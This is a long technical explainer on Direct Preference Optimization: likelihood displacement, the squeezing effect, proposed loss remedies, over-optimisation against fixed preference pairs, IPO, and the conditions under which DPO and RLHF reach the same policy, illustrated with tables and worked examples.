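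Discarding 85% to 95% of a dataset is a large loss, but Luo and colleagues also tried removing only half the pairs, which was enough to raise Gemma's refusals from 80.5% to 84.6%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the output layer and checks whether each one raises the chosen answer's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update, so it can use pairs whose two answers are about equally likely without running DPO on them.

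### The squeezing effect

Pushing one answer down can also make other answers less likely when the logits move independently. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Pushing one token down raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely token's logit rises most. When the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the other tokens can lose probability even though their logits rose.

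The table gives an invented example with four tokens, A to D, and one large downward push with no upward push.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Push D down | 89.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Push A down instead | 74.3% | 19.8% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

Pushing down the rarest token frees less than one percentage point of probability, but token A gains nine points. Most of that gain comes from tokens B and C, which training did not target. When the most likely token is pushed down instead, the other three all gain probability.

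In DPO, raising the probability of the preferred answer cancels this side effect at the first token where the two answers differ, but only partly cancels it at later tokens. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer's later tokens can then also make similar passages in other answers less likely, because the same weights produce them.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and many related texts, such as paraphrases of both, all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen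 answers. So the model had become more confident in outputs that were already likely, which may also explain why some DPO models produce repetitive text.

The effect should be strongest when the model would rarely give the rejected answers itself, as is often the case with off-policy data. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason why DPO tends to work better on answers sampled from the model being trained. But using such answers doesn't reliably prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used on-policy answers and displacement still occurred, while answers from other models, with clearer differences between chosen and rejected, caused none. In that case, the similarity of the two answers mattered more than their source.

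Ren and Sutherland also tested a remedy in which they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so pushing them down during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, this model lost slightly to one trained with SFT on the chosen answers alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

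### Remedies that change the loss

The older remedies change the loss to further encourage a high probability for the chosen answer. One adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, as Maiya and colleagues did when they trained characters. Another, DPO-Positive (2024), adds a penalty when a chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the refusal experiment, an added SFT loss prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES increased refusals more.

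Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, compared both methods with their own, which keeps the combined probability of the two answers constant. It adds the following penalty to the loss, where $\bar\pi$ is an answer's average probability per token (the geometric mean):

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)^2$$

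If the rejected answer loses probability, the chosen answer must gain it, because moving that probability to a third answer would raise the penalty. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with an SFT loss | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
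| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| DPO with normalised rewards | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

Both older methods did worse than plain DPO on all three models, and left two of them no better than before training, or worse. However, adding an SFT loss raised Mistral's average on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning by 3.9 points, while plain DPO lowered it by 2.8. Llama's collapse to 4.1% with an SFT loss looks more like a failed run than a typical result, since that model's implicit rewards ranked only 38% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly.

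Other methods weaken the downward push. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor below 1. A smaller factor keeps the chosen answers more likely, but the implicit rewards distinguish the two answers less accurately. With a factor of 0.95, each token of the chosen answers was on average about four times as likely as after plain DPO. A factor of 1.05, which strengthens the downward push, soon made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text.

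A fixed factor can't suit every pair, because the condition on the two gradients changes from pair to pair and during training. For the chosen answer to become more likely while the rejected one becomes less likely, the upward push must be stronger than the downward push by a ratio within a certain band. In the "No" and "Never" example, the band runs from 2.1 to 19, but DPO's ratio is always 1. The band narrows as the gradients become more closely aligned. Reward calibration, the method in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, estimates the lengths of the gradients during training and rescales the pushes to keep the ratio near the middle of the band.

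Several recent losses control each answer's likelihood separately. Cherednichenko and Klypa's Suan penalises both answers when their likelihood rises or falls relative to the reference model, and it kept the chosen answers near their original likelihood in Gemma 2. *ACPO* (2026) applies an asymmetric constraint to models that process images as well as text. In these models, the chosen answers' implicit reward rose until about step 1,000 and then fell under plain DPO, but stayed on a plateau under ACPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance.

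### Remedies that leave the loss or its pairs alone

Luo and colleagues keep the DPO loss and change how the optimiser computes each step. Their version of sharpness-aware minimisation moves the output layer's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. According to their analysis, this counteracts the downward push in the directions where it grows fastest. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on summaries, the method made the chosen answers more likely and stopped the most likely outputs from gaining probability. It added only 2% to 3% to the training time.

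In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) leave very common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks, out of the score. In a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, 69 such tokens made up 55% of the text in the answers and 86% of the overlap between the two answers in a pair. Masking them reduced the alignment between the chosen and rejected gradients at every checkpoint, though Saini and colleagues don't claim that this solves displacement in general.

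The table compares plain DPO with each remedy on the tests that its developers used. Higher scores are better.

| Remedy | Model | Test | Plain DPO | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.9 | Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 6.51 | 6.74 |
| Reward calibration | Mistral 7B | Average of six tests | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Reward calibration | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of six tests | 44.8 | 45.3 |
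| Sharpness-aware training | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Sharpness-aware training | Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Masking frequent tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.7% | 52.8% |

Most of the gains are small, and some were reported for a choice of settings that favours the remedy. DPO-Shift beat plain DPO in seven of 16 settings on Llama and in only three on Qwen 2. The one large gain, from reward calibration on Mistral, comes mostly from repairing a broken run. The plain DPO model scored 22.7% on a science test of mainly four-choice questions, about what guessing would achieve, while several other preference losses reached an average of about 36 on the same model without calibration. So reward calibration can prevent a collapse, but these results don't show that it improves a run that was already going well.

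### When to leave displacement alone

As Razin and colleagues point out, the success of plain DPO on general instructions suggests that displacement is often benign. A long answer can be worded in many ways, so its exact wording can become much less likely while the model gives equivalent answers more often.

Im and colleagues found a further reason by looking at individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. After DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but in a typical answer the worst-affected token had fallen by about 10. A fall of 10 makes that token, and therefore the whole answer, about 22,000 times less likely. If the token is an odd choice of word that the model can easily replace, its answers needn't get worse.

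Sometimes the chosen answers should become less likely. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, models improved by learning from the difference between two answers that were both worse than their own. Making the better answer more likely would have trained them to imitate a weaker model. This may partly explain why DPO-Positive and the added SFT loss did poorly on AlpacaEval, since both pull the policy towards the particular texts in the dataset.

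The refusal experiment shows where this argument fails. If the chosen answer represents a behaviour that the model must not lose, a developer should measure that behaviour directly and intervene if it declines. A drop in the chosen answer's log-probability is, by itself, a weak reason to change the loss.

### Pairs that differ only in a name

Displacement would also do harm if it affected a name, because the model can't replace a name with a synonym. The Deep Qwen pairs look risky by edit distance, since the two answers differ by one word, but CHES predicts a milder effect. If two answers are identical, $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the same, so the score is exactly zero and DPO has no effect. For a Deep Qwen pair, $H_w$ and $H_l$ are nearly equal, so the score would be close to zero, which predicts only a small change in the chosen answer as a whole. This is weak evidence about the name itself, because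 one token contributes only a small part of the score.

In the earlier renaming example, "Qwen" began with a probability of 95% after "I'm", and "Deep" with 1 in 100,000. The upward push on "Deep" therefore has a strength of almost 1, and the downward push on "Qwen" only 0.05, so the new name should gain probability at the start of training. This is the reverse of the "No" and "Never" example, where the chosen token was already likely and the rejected one rare.

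The risk of displacement comes later in training, once "Deep" has reached 81% and "Qwen" has dropped to 0.02%. The upward push on "Deep" then has a strength of 0.19, while the downward push on "Qwen" has a strength of nearly 1. Further training could take probability away from "Deep" and give it to tokens whose output vectors point away from that of "Qwen", which might include parts of other names. Any such decline would be slow, because the weight on the pair has fallen to about 0.02 by this stage.

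Running SFT on the new introduction before DPO would remove that protection. The SFT model would serve as the reference, so the margin would start at zero and the weight at one half. The new name would already be likely and the old one rare. DPO would therefore start under the conditions that led to displacement in the one-token experiments.

The source of the rejected answers should matter too. In Zhu's full run, they were the model's own replies, so there would be little squeezing. In the SmolLM2 exercise, they came from Qwen, so lowering their probability could make SmolLM2 more likely to say whatever it already tended to say about itself in response to each prompt. This could explain the inconsistent identities one learner saw, but so could the small model and short training.

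These are predictions from the theory. Razin and colleagues tested single words, general preference data and refusals, and Ren and Sutherland used general preference data, so neither study measured displacement on pairs that differ only in a name. The Deep Qwen demonstration shows the model's answers before and after training, but not the probabilities during training. A direct test would record the probabilities every few updates for "Deep", "Qwen" and the most likely other tokens after "I'm", and continue well after the model first gives its new name. Running it with and without SFT on the new introduction would show whether the order matters as much as the theory suggests.

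## Over-optimisation against a fixed set of pairs

A model trained with DPO often improves at first and then gets worse, even though its loss is still falling. RLHF has a similar problem because its reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, but the decline also happens with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

In DPO, the implicit reward takes the place of the reward model. Like the reward model, it comes from a limited set of pairs, and it only measures how much more likely training has made an answer. If a change in the shared weights happens to make an answer outside the data 1,000 times as likely, that answer's implicit reward rises by 0.69 at β = 0.1, and training never checks whether the answer is good. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists as a weakness of DPO that no theorem links a fall in the loss to a rise in the expected reward.

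Kim and colleagues proved that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while moving probability to answers outside the data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on a single preference pair to choose a sequence of actions. DPO and two related losses all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as you would expect if many policies fit the data equally well.

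### Win rate against KL divergence

In the main experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each model for one epoch with DPO, IPO (which uses a squared loss) and SLiC (whose loss drops to zero once the margin reaches 1), and tried seven values of β with each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with human-written ones.

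The win rate rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model increased, then peaked and fell. In the runs that allowed the most divergence, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, while KL divergence kept growing. With 128 pairs per update, that is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did at the same settings, performed worse and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model improved more for the same KL divergence, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Answer length also accounted for more of the implicit reward in the smallest model, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the curve, but performance still rose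 and then fell.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for RLHF. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The original formula uses β for $b$, but this β is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The value returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

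### Larger and newer models

Those results date from 2024, and the Pythia models were weak even then. More recent experiments on stronger models show the same rise and fall.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, used DPO to train three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. In all three, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly.

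*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. As the policy moved away from the reference model, it became better at ranking held-out pairs, but its win rate peaked and then declined. In a comparable run with GRPO, the reward model's score and the win rate both rose throughout the range tested.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) studies Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. When the smaller model was trained on UltraFeedback, some DPO and IPO runs got worse after about 1,000 updates, or roughly half an epoch. Results were similar for the larger model on another dataset.

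So the problem isn't limited to very small models. The peak came anywhere from a quarter of an epoch to several epochs into training, so a developer can't copy a safe number of epochs from someone else's run.

### Likelihood and entropy as warning signs

Shi and colleagues tested whether a developer could spot the decline from the model's probabilities. They trained models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, at six settings each. They then used a reward model to compare these models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models.

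Neither a higher probability for the chosen answers nor a larger gap between chosen and rejected answers reliably meant better output. The best models were usually in the middle of the range on both. Models that kept the probability of the chosen answers high recalled facts better on two sets of trivia questions, while models that let it fall somewhat gave more varied answers and often won more comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that the win rate rose and then fell as the chosen answers lost probability.

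Entropy was more informative. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Shi and colleagues computed it over the ten most likely tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Ten equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3.3 bits. If one token has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the entropy is 0.7 bits.

With DPO and IPO, entropy rose early in training and later fell. At first, the tokens of the chosen answers were the most likely ones, so lowering their probability brought it closer to that of the alternatives and raised entropy. Entropy fell once some alternatives overtook them and began to dominate. Output quality often peaked at the same time as entropy.

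The hinge loss produced a different warning sign. Entropy kept rising while the ten most likely tokens' share of the total probability shrank. The model then picked unlikely tokens more often, which can make it switch languages mid-answer.

Both measures take little compute to track during training, and Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold. They don't give a threshold that works across models, and some prompts, such as a request for a random number, should produce high entropy. A fall in entropy is a good reason to read the model's answers, but a weak reason to stop a run automatically.

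### Pairs with a certain winner

Part of the problem comes from the logistic loss. The weight on a pair, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the winner is certain, the loss approaches its minimum only as the margin approaches infinity, which requires the log-difference Δ to approach infinity too at any finite β. A higher β slows the growth of Δ but does not stop it.

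When labellers disagree, as in the earlier example where 77 out of 100 preferred the Aster answer, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin. If a share $q$ of them prefer the chosen answer, that margin is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

| Labellers who prefer the chosen answer | Best margin | Shift in the odds at β = 1 | Shift in the odds at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.4 | 4 times | 1 million times |
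| 90% | 2.2 | 9 times | 3.5 billion times |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99 times | 9 × 10¹⁹ times |
| 100% | infinite | no limit | no limit |

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that small samples can make an uncertain preference look certain. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. With only one label per pair, every pair looks certain. Similar pairs with conflicting labels can still limit how strongly the model fits each one, because they share the model's weights.

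In theory, RLHF has the same problem, since a preference that holds with certainty implies an infinite difference in reward. In practice, the reward model gives finite scores, partly because developers regularise it, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model.

The drift slows as the margin grows. Under plain gradient descent, if training could change the margin directly, the time to reach a margin $m$ would be proportional to $m + e^m - 1$. If a margin of 2 took 100 updates, a margin of 4 would take about 690 and a margin of 6 about 4,900. Adaptive optimisers can make the margin grow faster than this, because they enlarge the steps when gradients shrink.

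In every Deep Qwen pair, one response is certain to be preferred. The model should become nearly certain of its name, but DPO can't detect when the model has learned it, so further training can strengthen side effects and shortcuts.

### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to provide a stopping point. Its objective rewards a policy for the chance that its answer beats another one, minus a constant τ times the KL divergence. A chance can't exceed 100%, so even a certain preference has a finite reward. The resulting loss for a pair, leaving out a constant factor, is

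$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

At τ = 0.1, the target for the log-difference is 5, which means making the chosen answer about 148 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. At a log-difference of 3, the loss is 4 and training widens the gap. At 8, the loss is 9 and training narrows it. (Rafailov and colleagues scale the loss differently, with a target of 1 for the margin. With that version, the target for the log-difference at β = 0.1 is 10.)

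The table shows the best policy under each method for a case with two answers, where the reference model gives each answer half the time and everyone prefers the first.

| Strength of the KL penalty (β or τ) | Chance of the preferred answer, DPO | Chance of the preferred answer, IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% |

In a simulation with three answers, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO always converged on the answer that had won all its comparisons, however strong the penalty was. IPO stayed closer to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

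A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected answer a higher probability, if that answer's lead in log-probability under the reference model was larger than the target. This can happen when a model is trained to use a new name. In the earlier example, "Qwen" had a probability of 95% after "I'm" and "Deep" had 1 in 100,000, a difference of 11.5 in log-probability. If these tokens accounted for the whole log-difference, IPO at τ = 0.1 would stop with "Qwen" still about 640 times as likely as "Deep". The two names would become equally likely only at τ = 0.044. At τ = 0.025 the target would be 20, which in that example gives "Deep" a probability of 81%.

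IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves.

The experimental evidence moderately favours IPO. In the Pythia experiments, IPO kept KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same β, and it over-optimised less. However, Shi and colleagues saw IPO runs decline too. In He and colleagues' tests, IPO scored 72.8% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 69.1%, but they were almost level on the helpful-and-harmless data, at 84.5% and 84.3%.

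### Stronger penalties for unfamiliar answers

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that KL divergence itself is too weak a penalty when the data cover few of the possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in a million times and the policy always gives it. The KL divergence is 13.8, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 1.4 points of reward. If the implicit reward overrates the answer by 2 points, the penalty won't prevent the mistake.

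χPO adds a penalty based on chi-squared divergence. This penalty grows with the average ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities instead of its logarithm, so a ratio of a million is penalised much more heavily. χPO can provably compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that the answers in the dataset came from the reference model, which is often untrue.

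Barla and colleagues avoid that assumption by training several small adapters on separate parts of the data. Their method, PEPO, generates text by scoring each token based on the lowest probability that any adapter assigns it, so one adapter's mistake has less influence. With enough adapters, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, whereas DPO's fell. At their best epochs, PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons and χPO did so in 70.7%. On Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. However, PEPO slows generation, and its proof covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers.

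### What developers watch and adjust

Developers most often adjust β. In the Pythia runs, performance peaked earliest when β was lowest and the model could move furthest from the reference model. This is a reason to raise β, but in experiments that compared values of β, settings well below the default often performed best.

The evidence on the learning rate is less direct. Luo and colleagues' milder version of the refusal experiment used a low learning rate, but it also differed from the original in other ways, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the low learning rate.

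Limiting training to one epoch is common, but the Pythia results show that one epoch can already be too long. Saving several checkpoints within the epoch is safer, as long as the developer has a good way to choose between them. Validation loss is a poor guide, as Barla and colleagues found that stopping at its lowest point did not select the best checkpoint. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs is no better, since it kept improving in He and colleagues' DPO run after the win rate had begun to fall. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between this accuracy and the win rate among models of the same size.

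The more reliable approach is to generate answers to new prompts at each checkpoint and have people or a strong model judge them. This takes more work than reading a loss curve, but it measures what the developer wants to improve. For a renamed assistant, the prompts should include unrelated questions as well as questions about its name, because the assistant can keep giving the right name while its other answers get worse.

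More data can help too. When He and colleagues varied the amount of human preference data, ranking accuracy levelled off at about half the dataset, but the win rate kept improving. Fresh pairs sampled from the current policy gave mixed results. They raised IPO's AlpacaEval score from 72.8% to 74.8% but left DPO's at about 69%, and DPO's win rate on the helpful-and-harmless data was 81.7% with fresh pairs and 84.3% without. A learned reward model had labelled the fresh pairs, so its errors became part of the training data. Policies trained on these labels ranked held-out human preferences correctly less than half the time once they had moved far enough from the reference model.

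## When DPO and RLHF have the same solution, and when they do not

The DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective by exact algebra, so in principle both methods should arrive at the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as implicitly optimising the same objective as RLHF. That is true if four conditions hold:

- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- the policy network can represent the best policy;
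- the preference pairs cover the answers that matter;
- training reaches the minimum of the loss.

### The equivalence result

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a precise version. Let $\hat r$ be the reward that best fits the pairs. Suppose that RLHF can choose only from the implicit rewards available to DPO, and that the policy network can represent the best policy. Then, with β set to 1,

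$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \pi_{\text{RLHF}}$$

Both methods fit a reward to the same labels, and writing that reward in terms of a policy doesn't change which fit is best.

The result concerns the solution that training reaches, not the steps taken to reach it. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows that several other preference losses reduce algebraically to DPO's. PPO is outside that comparison because it weights each sampled answer separately and has no margin between a preferred and a rejected answer.

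*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that the equivalence also requires RLHF's best policy to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly. In the earlier worked example, the reference log-probabilities were −12 for the chosen answer and −2 for the rejected one, so at β = 0.1 the best policy favours the chosen answer only if its reward exceeds the rejected answer's by more than 1. But as the paper concedes, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even when the rejected answer stays more likely, so the two methods still agree. The paper proposes adding a constraint to the RLHF objective that favours the chosen answer, which changes the goal that both methods share.

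### Preferences that no score can represent

Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these preferences, a Bradley-Terry model would have to give A a reward 0.69 higher than B, B a reward 0.69 higher than C, and C a reward 0.69 higher than A, which is impossible. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

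Neither method would then move the policy away from the reference model. DPO and an ordinary reward model both rely on Bradley-Terry, so they fail in the same way here, and this failure by itself doesn't favour either. Swamy and colleagues consider the Bradley-Terry assumption unreasonable for data from many raters, and suggest models that predict the winner of each pair without scoring each answer.

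### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO treats the probability of every answer as freely adjustable, but a real network has too few weights for that. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds in that case. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the implicit rewards that the network can express and $n_{y,y'}$ for the number of times the data compare $y$ with $y'$. With unlimited labels and exact training, DPO finds

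$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_r(y \succ y')\big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that a labeller prefers $y$, and $p_r$ is the probability predicted using the reward $r$. DPO therefore picks the reward whose $p_r$ is closest to $p^*$ from $\mathcal{R}$, the set of rewards the network can express, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, DPO finds it whatever the mix of pairs, but otherwise the mix can change which reward DPO picks.

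Their example has three answers, with true rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. The table shows the calculation for β = 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
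| DPO, almost all pairs compare A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare A with B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, fresh pairs sampled from the policy | 11% | 63% | 26% | 1.36 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the second row, 73% of labellers prefer A to C. The policy can reproduce this only by raising A's probability, which makes the best answer rare and leaves the model worse than before training. The other conditions all hold, since the labels are accurate and unlimited, the reference model covers every answer, and training finds the exact minimum. RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model can score A and B independently.

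Their correction, AuxDPO, gives each training answer an extra adjustable number δ, so the loss on a pair becomes $-\log \sigma(m + \delta_w - \delta_l)$, with $m$ for the margin. Without a restriction, these numbers could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty that pushes them towards

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0$$

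Under RLHF, a reward that meets this condition has no net effect on the weights, at least near the reference model. In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same δ. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ accounts for. The result no longer depends on the mix of pairs. At β = 1 the policy gives B 51% of the time. This is a shift in the right direction but short of RLHF's 66%, because the guarantee holds only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference.

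Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Their theory may not fully explain this large gain. When a model has more weights than training answers, as is usual, δ = 0 may be the only exact solution to the condition. Some of the benefit could then arise because the penalty enforces the condition only approximately, for example if this lets δ absorb noisy labels.

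### Strong and weak reward models

RLHF uses a reward model and a policy, and either can be too limited in what it can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact training. It scores each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
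| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Same result | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

With an accurate reward model, RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may be a different one. If the reward model is the main source of error, RLHF optimises the wrong target, while DPO learns from the labels directly.

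One way to improve DPO is to label fresh pairs from the current policy during training. In the three-answer example, this brings DPO's result close to RLHF's but does not match it. Shi and colleagues construct another case in which fresh pairs give no improvement, even with a sampler designed to make DPO's updates resemble RLHF's. Fresh pairs can help in the bottom-right case, though. If the two models have exactly the same limits, ordinary DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and DPO with fresh pairs can outperform both.

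They checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than DPO with fresh pairs when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. These results confirm the direction of both effects in a small model, but they don't show which case is more common in practice.

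### Answers missing from the data

The KL penalty in RLHF averages log-ratios over the policy's own answers, so if the policy starts to produce a strange answer, the penalty applies to that answer. DPO computes these log-ratios only for answers in the data.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B about half the time each, and a nonsensical answer, C, once in a million. Labellers compare only A and B, 75% of them prefer A, and β is 1. The two policies below have the same DPO loss because both make A three times as likely as B.

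| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible policy | 75% | 25% | almost 0 | 0.13 |
| Nonsensical policy | 0.75% | 0.25% | 99% | 13.6 |

Under RLHF, the second policy loses 13.6 points of reward. It could be the best policy only if the reward model scored C about 18 points above A. The example is therefore consistent with the equivalence theorem, which allows any reward that fits the pairs, including absurd ones. A reward model whose scores stay within a moderate range rules out these absurd rewards.

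Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a formal separation. They show that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that for some constant $C$ every policy satisfies

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage means, in effect, that no possible answer is too rare under the reference model, assuming the preference pairs come from that model. RLHF needs coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it can measure and control that divergence. Without global coverage, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

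RLHF's weaker condition can still be hard to meet. Song and colleagues note that a limit on KL divergence allows very large ratios for individual answers. At a divergence of 1, an answer that the policy gives 10% of the time can be up to about 22,000 times rarer under the reference. Global coverage isn't enough for DPO either, as the three-answer example shows.

Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples, which need no labels or reward model. It did better than DPO at summarising Reddit posts and in general chat. Swamy and colleagues point out that such a penalty narrows the gap between DPO and methods that also score fresh answers, but doesn't close it.

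### Training that stops early

Even when DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, a real DPO run may stop well short of it, because the weight on a pair can shrink before the model comes to prefer the chosen answer. The weight shrinks faster when β is high. In the worked example, it has fallen to 0.27 at β = 0.1, but to 0.00005 at β = 1, by the time the two answers are equally likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* describes this fading gradient as a trap in which the loss keeps falling while the model still prefers the rejected answer.

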